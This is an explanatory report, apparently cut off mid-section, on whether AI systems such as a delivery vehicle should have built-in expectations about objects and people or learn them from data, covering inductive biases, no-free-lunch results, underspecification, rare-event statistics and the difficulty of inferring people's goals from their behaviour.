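# Should AI systems be built with expectations about objects and people, or learn them from data?

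## What it means to build an expectation into a machine

Machines that move among people have to predict things their sensors do not show, such as where a hidden pedestrian is or what a driver means to do next. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where those predictions should come from. Some want engineers to build basic assumptions about objects and people into a system before it learns anything. Others think a general learning method will pick up these assumptions from enough data, and a third group would teach them deliberately with selected training material. Philosophers and psychologists had a similar debate about the mind long before computers existed. Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure precedes experience, while empiricists hold that experience supplies nearly all of it. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist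 Gary Marcus (2018) traces the debate from Plato and Locke to the present and says that virtually everyone now grants a role to both genes and experience. The question is a practical one for AI because designers have to decide what a system starts with.

### A child behind a van

An automated delivery vehicle is driving down a residential street. A van is parked at the kerb ahead, and a child has just walked behind it. The vehicle's cameras now record the van but not the child.

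To pass safely, the vehicle has to predict several things that the current image does not show. The child still exists. She is probably still moving, and since she cannot pass through the van, she will come into view at one end of it. She is going somewhere, perhaps to a friend's house across the road, so she may step out in front of the vehicle. She may not have seen the vehicle, because the van blocks her view as well as the cameras'.

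Each of these is an expectation, a prediction that a system makes by default about how an object or agent will behave. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Continuity is the expectation that objects move along unbroken paths, and solidity is the expectation that they do not pass through each other. These three would be enough for tracking a rolling dustbin. The predictions about where the child is heading and what she has seen treat her as an agent with goals and incomplete information, and they can be wrong even when the predictions about objects are right. A program that tracks dustbins perfectly might predict that the child will keep moving at a constant speed, and be wrong when she stops, turns round or runs.

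### Biases, priors and what counts as innate

A learner can always generalize from a finite number of examples in more than one way. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization, other than the examples themselves. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) uses computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. The word does not imply prejudice here. A preference for simple explanations is a bias in this sense, and so is a preference for explanations in which a child who is hidden from view still exists.

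A prior is an inductive bias in the form of a probability, assigned before the data come in. The van shows why it can matter so much. Let h₁ be the hypothesis that the child is still behind the van, h₂ the hypothesis that she has ceased to exist, and d the observation that no child is visible. Bayes' rule gives

P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

Both hypotheses predict an image without a child, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the current image favors neither. The vehicle's answer therefore depends entirely on the ratio of the priors, whether a designer set them or the vehicle learned them from years of earlier footage.

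*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes putting core knowledge into priors of this kind. Core knowledge is the hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, that humans and other animals have innate systems for representing objects, agents, places and number. A learner would start by giving higher probability to models of the world that contain lasting objects and purposeful agents, so it would have fewer models to search through. The paper cites work in which researchers used core knowledge as a soft constraint on the programs that might explain an Atari video game. Their artificial players learned in a more humanlike way with the constraint than without it. But copying what humans are born with requires first choosing a list of systems, and the lists differ. Roy and colleagues count four, while *Possible Principles* has at least seven,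 including social groups and the mental states of others.

Marcus offers a formula that helps to separate two things people mean by "innate":

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Innate machinery, meaning a built-in way of learning or of storing what is learned, corresponds to a and r. Innate content, meaning a built-in concept or belief, corresponds to k. In the delivery vehicle, a memory with a separate entry for every object is machinery, and the proposition that hidden things continue to exist is content. The line between them is not sharp. If the memory keeps each entry until something deletes it, the vehicle will behave largely as if it had been given that belief, although nobody wrote the belief down.

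Marcus points out that when nativists, himself included, say something is innate, they often mean learning mechanisms more than specific knowledge. Evidence that a system learned object permanence therefore does not count against them by itself, because the system may have used built-in mechanisms to learn it.

### Where an expectation can go

If the engineers want their vehicle to treat the child as still there, they can build in that expectation at several places. These differ in how much the engineers specify and how much the vehicle learns from data.

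The bluntest option is a rule that applies at run time, whatever the rest of the system has learned. For example, if a pedestrian has disappeared behind an obstacle in the last ten seconds, the rule caps the vehicle's speed so that it can stop before it reaches the point where the pedestrian might emerge. The vehicle will slow down even if its neural network has no representation of the hidden pedestrian. But the rule covers only the situations its author thought of. It does nothing for a child who was already behind a van when the vehicle turned into the street, because the vehicle never detected a pedestrian disappearing.

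A hand-written module relies more on the rest of the system. For example, a learned detector can find people in each image, while ordinary code stores a track for each person, with a position and a velocity, and keeps updating it while the person is out of sight. The programmer decides how fast the uncertainty grows and when to drop the track. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) discuss a related but much richer mechanism, the "intuitive physics engine". This simulator, similar to those used in video games, reconstructs a scene as objects with properties such as mass and friction, then runs the scene forward to predict what will happen. They acknowledge that a neural network might learn to do the same thing implicitly.

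A designer can use a network's architecture to constrain what it can easily learn, without writing in any explicit belief. For example, the designer can give the network a set of memory slots and carry their contents over from one frame to the next, so that a representation of the child can persist. Training then determines whether a slot comes to represent the child, and whether that representation lasts while the child is behind a van for ten seconds. The classic architectural bias is convolution, in which a network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so that whatever it learns about children on the left of the picture also applies on the right. Convolution guarantees that shifting the input shifts the output correspondingly, a property mathematicians call equivariance.

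The engineers can also leave the network unchanged and change the training objective, the quantity that training reduces. They might mask out pedestrians in recorded footage and penalise the network whenever it gets their positions wrong. Or they might penalise errors in predicting the next stretch of video, whatever it shows, and hope that keeping track of hidden children lowers the error.

After fixing the objective, engineers still have to choose the training examples. A curriculum could begin with people who pass behind lamp posts, move on to parked cars, and end with vans and long waits, using simulation if there are too few recordings of real cases. The approach that builds in the least is to train a large model on whatever footage the fleet has collected, then check whether it predicts that the child will reappear.

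The rest of this report calls the rule, the module and the architecture built in, because the designer fixes them before training or imposes them at run time. An expectation is taught by design if the system acquires it in training from an objective, curriculum or dataset that somebody chose to produce it. It is learned from general data if nobody chose the data with that expectation in mind. Much real engineering falls somewhere between building an expectation in and leaving the system to learn it from general data.

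Designers can introduce the same bias at several points. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) give the example of a network whose output should not change when the picture shifts sideways. A designer can achieve this by combining convolution with pooling (a step that summarises neighbouring outputs), by averaging the network's predictions over shifted copies of the input, or by adding shifted copies to the training set. They describe priors and built-in structure as "training data in disguise", meaning that more built-in knowledge can make up for less data, and the reverse. They also note that a designer can introduce a bias unintentionally, for instance through the method that adjusts the network's weights.

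Specialists do not always agree on what is built into a system and what is learned. In a discussion at Stanford, Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, and Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist, differed over whether the designer builds in a convolutional network's layered hierarchy or the network learns it. Abigail See, who moderated the discussion, describes it in *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018).

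Roy and colleagues describe a range of systems. At one end, the task and surroundings are so constrained that a strong built-in bias is enough. These systems learn quickly from little data, and engineers can guarantee their performance, but they do not generalise. Towards the other end, systems are more flexible but need far more data. Roy and colleagues place most robots somewhere in the middle and say that a robot that operates for long enough will encounter situations that violate almost every prior assumption.

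### When an expectation bears on safety

Many of a vehicle's expectations could fail harmlessly, such as a prediction that the leaves on a tree will hold still. An expectation becomes a safety matter when its failure harms someone, the situation is rare in the training data, and the error causes damage before it can be corrected. The expectation that the car in front will keep to its lane meets only some of these conditions. A failure could be deadly, but ordinary traffic provides millions of examples.

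Suppose, for illustration, that one recorded clip in 100,000 shows a child walking behind a van and out into the road. A model that gets every such clip wrong and all the others right scores 99.999 per cent. Because the failure barely affects the average, training that minimises average error does very little to correct it.

The time a vehicle needs to stop makes this worse. A vehicle at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration b travels vt + v²/2b before stopping. At 30 kilometres an hour, with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about ten metres. If the child steps out six metres ahead, the vehicle hits her at roughly 25 kilometres an hour, however good its detector is. At 15 kilometres an hour, the same vehicle stops in about three and a half metres. The vehicle therefore has to slow down before she comes into view,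 so something other than seeing her has to trigger the braking.

A vehicle also cannot learn this by trial and error on the street. Roy and colleagues observe that exploring parts of the physical world carries an extremely high penalty, often without the agent knowing it, and that some events end all further learning. People seem to avoid this problem. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasts driving systems, which then needed millions of trials, with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours and can foresee that snow will be slippery without having driven on it.

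*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for applying neuroscience to AI safety, argues that humanlike inductive biases would help in such cases. The biases would constrain learning so that a system favours reasonable interpretations of limited data. They would also guide how it explores new situations and give it defaults for handling uncertainty. In the van example, this argument implies that a learner that already divides scenes into lasting objects would need only a few examples of hidden children to draw the right lesson. It would not have to drive past vans at full speed to learn that doing so is dangerous. When the cameras show nothing, it would assume that someone may be there, whereas another system might assume that the road is clear.

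This argument is plausible, and Mineault and colleagues illustrate it with people, whose grasp of object permanence helps them to explore safely. But they do not compare the harm done by a machine that has such biases with the harm done by a similar machine that lacks them. The argument also assumes that the default is a good one. An expectation that pedestrians look before they cross may hold for most adults, but building it in would give the vehicle a confident default that fails for this child. The roadmap recommends copying human cognition selectively, since people have systematic faults too. In its section on cognitive architectures, Mineault and colleagues concede that writing such biases down formally has proved "frustratingly difficult" outside small demonstration systems, and they propose that machines learn them from human behaviour instead.

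### Who wants what

Lake and colleagues made an influential case for giving machines something like a child's starting point. They use the phrase "start-up software" for capacities present early in human development, and focus on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, which are roughly the expectations about objects and agents in the van example. They mainly use Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo, to compare people with deep Q-networks, which learn from the pixels on the screen and the score. Two of the researchers watched an expert play for about two minutes. Within 20 minutes of practice, each had beaten the average score of the human expert in the original study of these networks. People generally did better after minutes than the networks did after almost a thousand hours. Lake and colleagues add that changing the objects' colour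 or the game's goal would ruin the network's performance unless somebody retrained it.

A reviewer of their draft objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had years of experience and the network started from nothing. The authors agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch. The comparison shows that prior knowledge speeds up learning, but it cannot show where that knowledge came from. The authors say they are agnostic about whether their "core ingredients" are innate, built in or learned. Their case therefore supports giving the delivery vehicle a model of objects and people before it goes onto the street, but does not establish how it should get that model. The machine results are also out of date. Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems had mastered individual Atari games, although with strategies markedly unlike those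 of human players.

Their argument about people applies more directly to the van. A programmer might try to handle other agents with cues, such as "slow down if a child is near the kerb". Lake and colleagues show how quickly such cues multiply. If one agent blocks another's way to a box, the blocker seems to be hindering. If the box contains something harmful that the other agent does not know about, the blocker is helping, and if the other agent is a known villain, the judgement changes again. Each variant needs another clause in the rule. A model that assigns goals and beliefs to agents can cover all the variants, and could infer from the van's position that the child has probably not seen the vehicle, without separate cues for vans, hedges and skips. This does not establish that such a model can be made reliable on a real street.

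Unlike Lake and colleagues, some researchers take a position on whether to build expectations in. Marcus wants AI research to pay more attention to innateness and has proposed ten candidate innate elements. François Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that general AI systems should hard-code the principles of core knowledge, including that objects persist and do not act on each other at a distance.

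The computer scientist Richard Sutton disagrees with them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he lists objects and multiple agents among the things that designers should not build in, and says they should supply only general methods for discovering such things. LeCun's view is similar. According to Marcus, LeCun held that none of the ten elements needed to be innate. In the Stanford discussion, LeCun called structure a "necessary evil", while Manning called it a "necessary good". LeCun wants systems to learn by predicting video. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he explains the hope that a system trained this way will work out that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently, but admits that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

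Yet LeCun agrees with Marcus that AI needs some structure to make sense of the world, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI and Psychology Researchers Debate the Future of Deep Learning*. He also tells Manyika that no learning system can be completely general. The current disagreement is over how much structure AI needs and whether it should include content such as "objects persist".

Advocates of teaching by design accept much of the nativists' list and try to teach it to systems through training. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) proposes that researchers create training experiences that take a system from simple competences to advanced ones. It draws on the core-knowledge domains that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted for its Machine Common Sense programme. Mineault and colleagues also belong in this group because they plan to learn biases from human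 data.

### Expectations are not motives

Every expectation in the van example is a prediction, and a prediction alone does not make a vehicle brake. Braking also depends on what the system's objective penalizes. If the objective covers only delivery time and damage to the bodywork, a vehicle that forecasts the child's path to within ten centimetres would still brake for her about as readily as for a dustbin of the same weight. An objective that puts the child's safety above everything else also fails to protect her if the system predicts an empty road.

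LeCun's design, which Meta AI published in 2022, separates expectations from motives. One module, the world model, predicts how a scene will develop so that the system can plan. It learns mostly from observation, and LeCun hopes it will learn what babies learn, including that a hidden object still exists. Another module computes cost. Part of it is trainable and forecasts future costs, but its core is hard-wired and can't be changed by training. The core registers things like damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded limits on behaviour. LeCun, a prominent opponent of built-in expectations, can therefore support built-in motives without contradicting himself.

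The distinction also affects how engineers should interpret a near miss. A vehicle that passes the van without slowing may have failed to predict the child, or it may have predicted her and given her little weight. These failures look the same from outside the vehicle, but the first requires a better expectation and the second requires a different objective. If the designers kept prediction and the objective in separate modules, they can check the logs to see which failure occurred.

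## Why no system learns from data alone

If the vehicle's logs contain no prediction of the child, more footage of children behind vans can help, but only when combined with an assumption about how the recorded cases relate to future ones. We can prove by counting that the first such assumption cannot come from the footage.

### Four completions of the same data

Suppose a learner has to predict whether a person who walks behind something will come out again. There are only four kinds of obstacle (a lamp post, a parked car, a van and a hedge), and the answer for each is always yes or always no. The training data cover only the lamp post and the parked car, and the answer for both is yes. The van and the hedge could each be yes or no, so four combinations of answers fit the data. A learner that uses only the training data must make the same predictions whichever combination is true, because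 the data are the same. The table gives the scores of three learners on the two unseen obstacles.

| Truth for van and hedge | Learner A predicts yes, yes | Learner B predicts no, no | Learner C predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| yes, no | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| no, yes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| no, no | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Learner A, which expects people to reappear, does no better on average than Learner B, which expects them to vanish. More data would not change this as long as some inputs remain unseen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input each label occurs in the same number of them.

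This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that for any two learning algorithms, loosely speaking, as many possible truths favour the first as favour the second. This applies even when comparing cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-back data, with its reverse, choosing whichever does worst. The theorem counts only errors on inputs outside the training set and gives all possible truths equal weight. It holds for simple right-or-wrong scoring but not for every other measure of error.

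Critics have focused on Wolpert's equal weighting of all possible truths. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the best guess about a new case stays at fifty-fifty no matter how many cases came before. They see no reason to accept that assumption. Even without it, every algorithm that takes in only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so every such algorithm has a bias. They add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses. The model makes the bias explicit, and mathematical guarantees about the algorithm hold relative to that model.

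Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies even if the bias came from earlier experience, because learning what kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem. A vehicle might bring its bias from other driving tasks, for example, and an infant might owe it to evolution. They illustrate the result with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings a different input, and only creatures with the right output survive. After three days, the survivors are all correct on the three inputs that have come up. If the original population was an even mix of all possible functions, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day, the rate expected by chance.

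They point out that real evolution did not start from an even mix, because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones. Even if nativists are right that infants are born expecting objects to persist, that expectation had to evolve from something, and a bias towards simple circuits is not an expectation about objects.

### Why real data are easier than the theorem suggests

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that the theorem averages over all possible datasets, nearly all of which are unlike real data. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given dataset. A very short program can print "yes" a thousand times, but the shortest program that reproduces a thousand coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the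 list of results. Nearly all possible datasets resemble the coin tosses. Among long strings of bits, at most about one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well, so a learner that favours simple explanations can do well in many fields.

Experiments suggest that neural networks already favour simple patterns. In one, researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small pictures and gave them to a convolutional network. Such a network is built to assume that neighbouring pixels are related. In these pictures they weren't, but the network still classified the data well. In another experiment, the probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to produce it got longer. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had seen no data, produced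 simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would.

So some bias is necessary, but it does not have to be about objects or agents. A general preference for short descriptions would favor Learner A, because "people come out again" is a single rule, whereas Learner B needs one rule for lamp posts and cars and another for vans and hedges. Sutton's position requires this kind of bias. But the experiments do not show that this bias is enough to produce object permanence, because none of them involved a hidden object.

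Simplicity, measured by the length of a description, also depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions in some language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1940s with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would need the longer definition. For a neural network, the architecture and the form of the input serve as the language. Researchers have to test whether "the same child, now hidden" is a short description for a network that receives pixels.

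Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to everything the learner can already use, including its own code and any pretrained models. They prove a bound for an idealised learner that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones. Apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can outperform this learner only by the amount of extra information about the data in that predictor's code. On this account, an engineer who writes object permanence into a vehicle gives it information, which helps if the system lacks it but adds little if the system has already learned it from years of video. But no computer can run the ideal learner, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that modern networks approximate it as preliminary.

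### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Goldblum and colleagues ask whether a learner can handle a given kind of problem. They distinguish this from whether a trained model copes with inputs unlike its training data. The second question is more urgent for a self-driving vehicle on an unfamiliar street, and a good average score doesn't show that the vehicle will cope there.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-back data of the same kind. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images,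 with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on the distorted ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on some 300 million images, was more accurate but still showed the effect. These models date from 2020, so the size of the spread may differ in current systems.

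The same group's epidemic example shows how this can happen even when the model is exactly right. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Infections grow by about 25 per cent a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.35 and D = 10. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 36 per cent. The early data fit both equally well, so the forecast depends on the values at which the fitting procedure started.

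The same problem could arise with hidden pedestrians. Suppose that everyone in the training footage who goes behind an obstacle comes out within two seconds. One model might learn to keep track of a hidden person indefinitely, and another might learn to drop her after three seconds. Both would get the same test scores, but the second would lose track of a child who stopped behind a van for more than three seconds to tie her shoe. Footage can also leave a pedestrian's goal unclear, since one path may suit several destinations.

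D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong behaviour improves a model's score on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its score, because the marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images. With underspecification, a well-behaved model would score equally well, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. Designers can therefore add the right bias without losing test accuracy. They also need tests aimed at the behaviour in question, such as footage with long waits behind vans, because the ordinary test set will not reveal which model they have.

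Recent theory tries to state when a model's behaviour will carry over to new conditions. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network might have learned to tell cats from dogs whatever the pixel's colour, or it might have learned to swap the two answers when the pixel is not red. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, but the second would mislabel any picture where that pixel is yellow.

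Their first theorem covers cases that are rare in training but not absent. If hidden children are a hundred times rarer in the training data than on the street, a learner needs roughly a hundred times as many examples to get the same guarantee. The guarantee disappears for any kind of case that never occurs in training, and they say most of the cases people care about are of this kind.

Their second theorem goes further by assuming that the truth depends on only a few features of the input, and that the learner considers only rules of this kind. A rule that fits enough training data will then carry over to any new setting in which the features used by the rule and by the truth are distributed as before, even if everything else changes. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so the learner can search many features for the few relevant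 ones without needing many more examples. For the vehicle, this means that the colour of the van can change freely if neither the truth nor the learned rule depends on it. But if time out of sight affects the answer and the footage contains only short waits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule will work for long ones.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. A system that represents people and obstacles can treat "a person went behind that obstacle and has not come out" as one feature, but for a system without those representations, it depends on thousands of pixels over many frames. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, which makes it less sensitive to how the inputs are encoded, but no weighted sum of pixels corresponds to "the same child". A bias towards using few features may therefore need a second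 bias, or a lot of earlier learning, to provide the right features.

Two other recent works also conclude that generalising requires assumptions. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, success in a new environment depends on some assumed relation between that environment and the ones in training. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a causal version of the no-free-lunch theorem, in which no algorithm can generalise across all possible changes of environment without assumptions about what causes what. Neither result specifically requires assumptions about objects or agents.

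### A thousand vans and no child

Rare events are a problem even when the training data come from the right streets. If the probability that a child steps out from behind a given van is p, the chance of passing n vans without seeing this happen is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million only after the vehicle has passed about 3 million vans without a child stepping out. If one child does step out, the number of vans needed rises to about 4.7 million.

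A single vehicle that passes 100 vans a day would need 82 years to pass 3 million. A fleet of 1,000 would need a month. So a large operator can collect enough data on one common situation, provided the vans are independent of each other and resemble those the fleet will meet later. If the fleet collected its data in August, while children were away on holiday, the data would be of little use in September.

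When the vehicle has passed only a few vans, its estimate depends heavily on its prior. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to write a prior about a rate, and its two parameters work like counts of imaginary earlier cases. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the vehicle makes predictions as if it had already passed *a* vans where a child stepped out and *b* vans where none did. If it then passes *n* real vans and no child steps out, its predicted probability that a child will step out at the next van is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

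Suppose two vehicles have each passed 1,000 vans without a child stepping out from behind one. The first began with Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, and it now predicts a rate of 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. The second began with Beta(50, 9950), perhaps because its designers had records of 10,000 similar vans in which a child stepped out 50 times. It now predicts 50/11,000, or about 0.45 per cent. The first vehicle was far more cautious at the start, since a flat prior implies that a child will step out from behind every second van, but its estimate fell below the second vehicle's after about 200 vans.

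Which estimate is better depends on where and when the vehicle passed the 1,000 vans. If it passed them all during school hours, the second prior is safer for the children who come home at half past three, because it keeps a short, unrepresentative run without incident from counting for too much. If the district has no children, the second vehicle is too cautious and will stay so for a long time, because it has to pass 40,000 vans without incident before its estimate falls to the 0.1 per cent that the first vehicle reached after 1,000. The choice of prior affects whether the vehicle brakes only if its objective sets the threshold for braking somewhere between the two estimates. A vehicle that slows for any risk above 0.2 per cent would slow under the second prior but not the first, while one that slows for a risk of one in 100,000 would slow under both.

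No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor based on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Suppose a vehicle assigns zero probability to "a person can be behind a van without being visible". When a child steps out, the vehicle has to infer something else, such as that a new person came into existence at the edge of the van, and it will still infer this after a thousand more children step out.

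Even a tiny positive prior avoids this. If the odds on the correct hypothesis start at one to a million, and each child who steps out is 100 times more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival, the odds are even after three children and 100 to one in favour after four. Ebtekar and colleagues use a more general result: when a learner combines many predictors and gives one of them the initial weight w, its total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this is about 20 bits, however long the learner runs. The bound grows without limit as w approaches zero.

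Ordinary design decisions can have the same effect as a prior of zero, which few engineers would choose on purpose. If the tracking code deletes every hidden pedestrian after ten seconds, the vehicle cannot represent a child who has been behind the van for twelve seconds. Training on more footage will not help, because training does not adjust the ten-second limit.

### Soft and hard constraints

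A soft constraint makes some hypotheses less probable but can be outweighed by enough data, while a hard constraint rules them out entirely. Designers often implement a soft constraint by adding a penalty to the prediction error during training. A penalty of −log P(h) on each hypothesis h has the same effect as a prior P(h). When P(h) is zero, the penalty is infinite, so a hard constraint is the limiting case of a soft one.

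Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with soft constraints. In one example, they fitted curves with a high-degree polynomial and penalised the coefficients more heavily the higher their degree. With few data points, the penalty kept the curve simple, and the model did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial. With many points, the data outweighed the penalty, and the model did as well as a high-degree polynomial with no penalty. A hard limit to the low degree would have gained nothing when data were scarce and lost accuracy when they were plentiful. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) found, in an exploratory test with a misaligned symmetry, that a wrong hard constraint can be worse than none.

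The case for soft constraints is strongest where competing models fit the data equally well. If two such models differ only in how long they keep track of a hidden child, even a slight preference for the longer memory decides between them. The case is weaker where the data are plentiful but misleading. Enough footage of quiet streets will shrink any soft expectation of a hidden child almost to nothing, even if the vehicle has driven only during school hours, when most children are in class. Goldblum and colleagues judge their models by overall accuracy, which an error this rare barely affects.

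Hard constraints hold up against misleading data, but they cause errors when the designer is wrong. Suppose a self-driving car has a built-in assumption that anyone who goes behind a parked van stays there until they come out at one end. This is usually correct, but if a child climbs in through the rear door and the van drives away with her, the car will continue to represent a hidden pedestrian in the empty parking space. The error comes from the specific assumption about where she could go, not from object permanence, since the child still exists.

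Much of this risk goes away if the hard constraint restricts the vehicle's actions but leaves its estimates open to revision. A speed limit beside parked vans applies whether the estimate is 0.45 per cent or one in a million, and the vehicle can keep refining the estimate. If the limit turns out to be unnecessary, the vehicle will have lost some time at each van, and engineers will be able to see from the recorded estimates that they can relax the limit.

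## Why people's goals cannot be inferred from behaviour alone

A vehicle can slow down beside every parked van without knowing what anyone behind it wants, but this works less well for a woman standing in plain view at the kerb. If she wants to cross, the vehicle should stop for her, but if she is waiting for a friend, stopping only holds up traffic. She might also want to cross but wait because she has misjudged the vehicle's speed. One way to find out what people at kerbs want is to watch many of them and infer their goals from their behaviour.

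Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores the actions open to a system in each situation, and the system searches for behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. It needs an account of how people get from what they want to what they do, since they forget things, plan badly and misjudge speeds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this account a planner. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

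p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to find both p and R.

### Three explanations of one pedestrian

Suppose the woman waits whenever the next car is less than six seconds away and otherwise crosses, and the vehicle already knows this, so it can predict everything she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same generous assumption in their proof. Even then, at least three planner-reward pairs fit her behaviour.

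| Planner | Reward | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | +1 for waiting in short gaps and crossing in long ones, 0 for anything else | She does exactly what she wants |
| Always picks the worst action | −1 for waiting in short gaps and crossing in long ones, 0 for anything else | She wants to step out in front of cars and never manages it |
| Waits in short gaps and crosses in long ones, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her behaviour is a reflex |

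The three pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot show which one is correct. But they imply completely different ways to help her. Under the second pair, a vehicle trying to give her what she wants would try to get her into the traffic.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable score by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

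A preference for simple explanations can help a learner generalise despite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not help infer the woman's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Goldblum and colleagues, measure simplicity by program length. A short program can apply the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the woman's behaviour and so work out her policy, which means no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only a few lines of code on top of the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length. The true pair is probably much longer, because it would have to include details such as how far she overestimates the speed of a loud motorbike and whether she does so more when she is tired.

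The claim that the true pair of planner and reward is longer is a conjecture, supported by arguments but not proved. A related result does not depend on it. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

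Knowing how a person reached a decision might help to reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet against Bob. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could tell from her code whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A vehicle cannot inspect a pedestrian's reasoning in this way.

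The vehicle can still predict the woman's behaviour, since all three pairs get it right. If it only has to avoid hitting her and knows her policy, it doesn't need to know her goals. In practice, though, it has seen only a sample of behaviour, mostly other people's. Inferring goals helps it predict what people will do in situations that nobody has recorded, but a wrongly inferred goal can make those predictions wrong.

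### The usual built-in assumption

To make progress, researchers usually fix the planner in advance. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

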